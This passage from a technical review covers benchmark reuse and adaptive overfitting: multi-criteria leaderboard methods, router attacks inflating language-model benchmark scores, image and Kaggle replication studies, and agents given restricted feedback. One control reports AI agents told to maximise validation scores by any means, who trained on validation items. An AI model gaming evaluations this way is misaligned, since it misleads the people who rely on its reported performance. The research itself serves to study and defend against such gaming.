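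One possible compromise is to permit only a few weightings. By the same argument about records, $m$ permitted weightings have a capacity of at most $1+m\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$. Three weightings, say for schools, hospitals and software firms, allow at most 61 successive leaders at a margin of 5 points, however many criteria they combine.

An evaluator can also keep a single ranking but choose an index that penalises imbalance. *Libra-Leaderboard* combines a safety score $x$ and a performance score $y$, both with 1 as the best value, into

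$$1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}.$$

A model that scores 0.8 on both criteria gets a combined score of 0.8, while a model that scores 1.0 and 0.6 gets only 0.72, despite having the same average. This makes it harder for a strong score to offset a weak one and still leaves only one record to beat, but the combined score doesn't help readers who weigh the criteria differently.

### Frontier Ladder

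Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to many weightings. The obvious way to do this, testing each new model under the current user's weighting, can fail completely. Suppose the evaluator has kept a model with the profile (0, 1), a new model arrives with the profile (1, 0), and the current user puts all the weight on the first criterion. Lower scores are better, so the evaluator discards the new model, which scores 1 to the old model's 0. The next user puts all the weight on the second criterion. The discarded model would have scored 0, but the evaluator reports 1, which is the largest error possible.

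*Frontier Ladder* therefore tests each model under every permitted weighting. The evaluator begins with a retained set containing only the worst possible profile, with a loss of 1 on every criterion, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the model's profile on the hidden items.
2. Find the weighting under which the model most improves on the best retained profile. If every weighting is permitted, a standard linear program does this efficiently.
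3. Compare that improvement with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison. If the improvement falls short, discard the model.
4. Otherwise, add noise to each number in the profile and put the noisy profile into the retained set.
5. Answer the user's request with the best score in the retained set.

Suppose the evaluator has kept the profiles (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). A new profile of (0.4, 0.4) improves on them most at equal weights, where it scores 0.4 and they each score 0.5. With a target error of 10 points, the threshold is half a point, so the evaluator would almost certainly keep the new profile.

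The noise serves the same purpose as in the reusable holdout. The privacy loss depends mainly on how many profiles the evaluator keeps. Each kept profile must beat all the earlier ones by a margin under some weighting, so the frontier capacity limits their number. If $L$ is that limit, the required test set size grows roughly with $\sqrt L$. Rounding the kept profiles instead of adding noise would also give a guarantee, but the required size would grow roughly with $L$ instead of $\sqrt L$. The evaluator can also publish all the kept profiles, and their best scores are then accurate for all weightings at once, with a test set of about the same size.

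The guarantee requires many more test items as the target error shrinks. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items with one criterion, the same as for Hardt's method, and about 23 times as many with five. The general limit on the capacity is also very loose at realistic sizes, at about 160,000 profiles for two criteria and a target error of 10 points. This limit doesn't help a leaderboard with fewer submissions than that. Its evaluator could just as well add noise to each requested best score, which works for any number of criteria with a test set of order $\sqrt k$. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could do better at practical benchmark sizes.

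### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether the problem appears with real scores, Allouah and Duchi attacked snapshots of four benchmarks. They used recorded item scores, so they didn't have to run any models. Each attack starts from two good models that make different mistakes, such as Grok 4 and o3 on HELM Capabilities. A *router* sends each prompt to one of the two, following a random rule that the attacker fixed before seeing any results on the reused items. Some routers happen to send many of the reused prompts to the model that handles them better.

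As in the attack with random programs, the attacker submits thousands of routers, then combines those that did well into a final router by majority vote.

The experiment compares two kinds of feedback. Under *scalar feedback*, the evaluator publishes a router's average score only if it sets a new record, and the attacker keeps the routers that set records. Under *Pareto feedback*, the evaluator publishes a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission *dominates* it, meaning the earlier one is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The undominated score profiles make up the Pareto frontier, which *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes to identify in arenas where people compare models on several objectives. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker keeps the rules of published routers whose average loss is below the midpoint between the two original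 models' average losses.

Each attack used 32,768 submissions, except on LiveBench, where it used 2,048. The researchers ran 250 trials, each with a new split of the items into a reused set and a held-out set. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published average loss and the best average loss on held-out data. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap over the trials, in percentage points.

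| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

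No final router ranked first on held-out data in any trial, so every first place on the reused items was false. On HELM Capabilities, where the routers competed with 68 real models, their average rank under Pareto feedback was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones. The two original models ranked third and seventh on the full benchmark, so on fresh prompts the routers did about as well as choosing between those two models at random.

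The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the profiles of about 13,000 random routers in an average trial, or 40% of those submitted. With ten criteria, a random router is often the best so far at some combination of tasks. Scalar feedback revealed only two routers' profiles in all 250 trials combined. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed an average of about 1,018 profiles per trial, and scalar feedback revealed 2.2.

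The Pareto attack seems to have failed only when the attacker did not have the published profiles of both original models, which are needed to calculate the midpoint. On each benchmark, the false-winner rate equals the share of trials in which both profiles were available.

The high scalar rate on LiveBench shows that a small sample can also make a leaderboard harder to reuse. LiveBench had only 204 reused items, and the best of 2,000 random routers can look very good on so few.

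The attack's 32,768 submissions are a large number for one developer, about 15 times the 2,148 language models that *COPA* (2025) counts on the Open LLM Leaderboard, compared on seven criteria. But false-winner rates under Pareto feedback rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so a much smaller attack could have produced many of the same false winners.

### Requiring a larger improvement

Allouah and Duchi then tested Frontier Ladder's margin without its noise. The evaluator published a router's profile only if it beat every earlier submission by more than $\gamma$ under some weighting. This requirement is stricter than the Pareto rule even when $\gamma$ is tiny. For example, if lower values are better, neither (0.1, 0.9) nor (0.9, 0.1) dominates (0.45, 0.6), but no weighting makes (0.45, 0.6) the best of the three.

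Requiring a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities cut the false-winner rate from 93.2% to 66.8% under Pareto feedback and from 56.0% to 8.4% under scalar feedback. The margin probably helps less under Pareto feedback because a router can clear it on any one weighting, including one that puts all the weight on a single task. The reused set averages about 210 items per criterion, so two lucky answers can raise the score on one criterion by nearly a full percentage point.

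Larger margins produced fewer false winners, but they also held back real improvements, so the leaderboard's best scores lagged behind the true ones. At large margins, this lag made the published scores less accurate on three of the four benchmarks. An evaluator who considers only false winners would therefore set the margin too high.

### Ordinary development and safety metrics

These are constructed attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Developers don't normally submit thousands of random routers, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites evidence that long reuse of two image benchmarks caused little overfitting. One explanation for such results is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the best earlier model. The attacks weaken this explanation, because that habit protects a test set with one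 ranking but may not protect one with hundreds.

The theory also assumes that an attacker can create any profile they need. In practice, a developer can make a model worse on a chosen criterion but can't make it better at will, so the available sequences may be much shorter. Jung and colleagues calculated separate rankings for different kinds of prompts, and the correlations of these rankings with the overall ranking ranged from 0.60 to just over 0.93. Models that did well on one kind of prompt usually did well on others, which leaves fewer combinations on which a new model can take the lead.

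The benchmark attacks used only scores on tasks such as question answering, reasoning and translation as criteria. Applying the results to safety metrics is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the theory covers any losses between 0 and 1. Low rates reduce the capacity at a given margin. If no harm rate exceeds 5%, a margin of one percentage point allows only as many successive leaders as a margin of 20 points would on the full scale. But an evaluator measuring such low rates needs errors well below one point, so smaller margins matter, and these raise the capacity again.

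The relationships between the metrics probably matter more than their number. If one underlying ability moved every harm rate in proportion, 50 rates would have no more capacity than one. If reducing one harm tends to increase another, as when a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones, more models can rank first under some weighting of the metrics. An evaluator can't yet use favourable relationships between metrics to justify a smaller test set, because nobody has shown that a method can adapt to the capacity of real models without knowing it in advance.

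## How much overfitting has been observed

The majority-vote attack shows how misleading a reused test set can become, but most developers aren't deliberately trying to inflate their scores. Studies that compare reused test items with fresh ones have mostly found little *adaptive overfitting*, meaning scores that are too high because developers responded to earlier results on the same items. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy or another single score, and much of it comes from image classification.

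### New test sets for two image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had worked on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process as closely as they could.

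Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Each point that the later models gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If these models had mainly adapted to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

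A harder test can produce these slopes even if later models generalise no better than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues convert each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Of the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary, the strongest lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5, but both fell by 0.45 on the normal scale. We would expect equal falls on this scale if the new images were harder by the same amount for every model.

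The choice of images can cause drops of this size. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates. The sets differed in how often labellers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. These results don't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by a similar amount, since that would also leave the rankings unchanged. Testing for that requires old and new items from exactly the same distribution.

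### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 public items or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gaps were smaller among the top submissions. But the theory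 predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

Overfitting in practice can be far less than the worst case. One speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items. With that many exact scores on a yes-or-no test of that size, a single attacker could work out every answer. Yet the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. One reason may be that the submissions came from many teams, and each team could combine only its own models.

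In several competitions, public and private scores differed by more than chance alone would produce, especially among the top tenth of submissions, which suggests some overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, these gaps were at most about one point, which matters little when judging a model's accuracy but can decide who comes first. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because models with nearly equal scores often swap places through noise alone.

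### Why ordinary reuse does less harm than an attack

Mania and colleagues argue that similar models limit overfitting because they tend to fail on the same items. If every model a developer might submit closely resembles one of a limited set, there are fewer ways to fit the sample by accident. The researchers found that the ImageNet models were very similar to each other, as were CIFAR-10 models from a large random search and from an automated search for network designs.

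However, their theorem for adaptive testing requires very strong similarity. With 100 submissions and 50,000 images, it can lower the bound on the error from about 29 points to 9.5. This requires a restricted collection of stand-ins in which every possible submission has a match on at least 98.5% of images, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. The ImageNet models matched each other on 85% of images on average, though each model may match the models most similar to it more often.

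Another explanation is the large number of possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, so models that guess at random all score about the same, and their scores reveal little about the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of submissions needed to overstate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, submissions and test items.

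Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, using a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack overstated accuracy by about 3 points. On a yes-or-no test with the same 50,000 items, the majority-vote formula gives an overstatement of about 10 points.

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers use feedback sparingly and respond mainly to clear improvements. Recht and colleagues said their own results gave little reason to prefer this explanation to one based on a limited range of models. Blum and Hardt's explanation is hard to test on people, who can't forget the scores they have seen, but AI agents can start again with no memory of an earlier run.

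### Research agents with restricted information

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measured how much information from a reused test set ends up in a successful model. In the experiments, an agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program and saw each model's score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some basic code. All the agents ran on Claude Opus.

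The eight tasks were:

- predicting income from census data
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- classifying CIFAR-10 images
- classifying ImageNet images
- training an image generator
- training a language model
- training a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer

The explorer's validation scores stayed close to its held-out scores in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues then tried to reproduce 41 models that had each set a new record during a search. With 32-token summaries, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply with eight.

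The 5% criterion is loose. A reproducer with no summary reached 79.2% accuracy on the census task and 91.1% on film reviews, while the best models reached about 82% and 94%. An empty summary would therefore have passed on both tasks, so we can learn little about the summaries from the eight successes on those tasks. The criterion could also miss an overstatement of one or two points.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

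A short description limits overfitting for the same reason that the Ladder's small number of possible histories does. If the validation set can influence the final model only through one of $M$ possible messages, a union bound over the $M$ resulting models limits the error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of validation items. A strategy tailored to many individual items would need a long message to describe them, whereas "use a larger network and a lower learning rate" is short.

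The formal guarantee for 32 tokens is weak, however. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the paper's count gives about $10^{165}$ possible messages, and the bound with 5,000 items is about 20 points. In principle, 61 tokens could encode all 1,000 choices of which programs to reverse in the majority-vote attack. The summaries themselves are more convincing evidence, because they contained familiar machine-learning shorthand for network designs and training settings. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

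Restricting what the explorer sees gives a much stronger guarantee. In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, the error bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. If the explorer saw every exact score, the same kind of counting argument would give a bound of about 20 points.

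On held-out data, the explorer with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed the one with full scores in all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. These agents evidently didn't need precise scores to make progress. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, but it doesn't show that human developers ignore the extra detail when they have it.

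As a control, Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means, gave them the validation examples and, on several tasks, shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Of 102 record-setting models, 38 scored more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Reproduction with 128-token summaries failed for all 38 and for six of the other 64.

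The control shows that short summaries don't carry over gains from memorised examples. But the explorers got those gains by training on the validation items, so the control doesn't test whether the method can detect overfitting from scores alone. The model behind the agents may also have seen some of these public data sets during its own training. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results but can't rule it out.

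### Tuning on test labels

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measures the effect of using test labels to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. For each of eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, the researchers trained models with 30 random settings. They picked the best model once by its validation score and once by its test score, then compared the two models' test scores. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits, training 36,000 models in total.

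Tuning on the test set raised scores for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. The average increase was between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.99 and 1.58 points on MRPC, a much smaller data set of sentence pairs labeled by whether they mean the same thing. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on the test set picked the same model as tuning without it, so the score did not rise.

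The rankings of the eight designs were identical on three benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, and the leader never changed. This stability depends on tuning every design in the same way. On MRPC, the top two designs scored 86.2% and 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If only the runner-up had used the test labels, it would have scored 87.1% and taken first place.

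The settings were chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores, so the experiment measures the bias from picking the best of 30 models. A developer who studies each result before choosing the next settings could overfit more. Searches that learn from earlier scores can overfit even ordinary validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no overfitting in about 60% of searches. Bertran and colleagues describe the overfitting in the rest as usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the search chose worse settings than a simple default.

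### Publishing only the best attempt

Developers can also inflate a score by testing several finished models and publishing only the best. In the earlier example of ten equally good models, this raised the top score by about two points. A developer who tests ten variants privately would have that advantage over a rival who submits one.

Picking the best-scoring variant differs from adaptive overfitting, because the developer can build all the variants before seeing any scores. With the random programs, picking the best one inflated the score far less than the majority vote did. Selection also differs from training on test items, since a program that memorised the answers would score 100%.

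Language-model developers have openly reported selected results. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, the developers of BERT, an early language model, restarted training several times on some small tasks and kept the model that did best on the development set. The developers of its successor, RoBERTa, kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported that accuracy. Allouah and Duchi, citing Singh and colleagues (2025), warn that developers now have a commercial reason to game language-model rankings.

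### Why safety metrics may be different

None of these studies compares the rate of harmful behaviour on reused items with the rate on fresh items. The closest is Bertran and colleagues' reward-modelling task, which uses people's preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Its metric is average prediction loss, which gives little information about how often a model behaves harmfully.

A gap that is negligible for accuracy can be large relative to the rate of a rare harm. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 requests. A test with 10,000 items will contain about ten failures. If developers fix only those ten, the measured rate falls to zero while the rate on fresh items stays near 0.1%. The test is then useless for estimating the harm rate, even though the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, which is about the size of the tuning effect on CIFAR-10 and too small for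 the Kaggle comparison to have detected.

Safety developers may also have more information than a score. Kaggle participants didn't have the test labels, but developers can infer them on many safety tests because the right response is to refuse. If developers can also read the failed prompts, they can train the model on them or on close variants. This would be more like the control with deliberate overfitting than the experiments where agents saw only scores.

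The explanations for mild overfitting may be weaker here too. A test that records only whether a model refuses is close to a two-class problem, so it lacks the protection against overfitting that many possible answers provide. Responding only to clear improvements may also protect less when there are many metrics, as the router attacks suggest.

An evaluator could measure overfitting directly by copying Kaggle's design, splitting a bank of safety prompts at random before development begins, giving developers results from only one half, and comparing the two halves afterwards. If the harm rate is 0.5% on the reused half and 1% on the fresh half, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level needs about 4,700 items in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it needs about 47,000 in each half.
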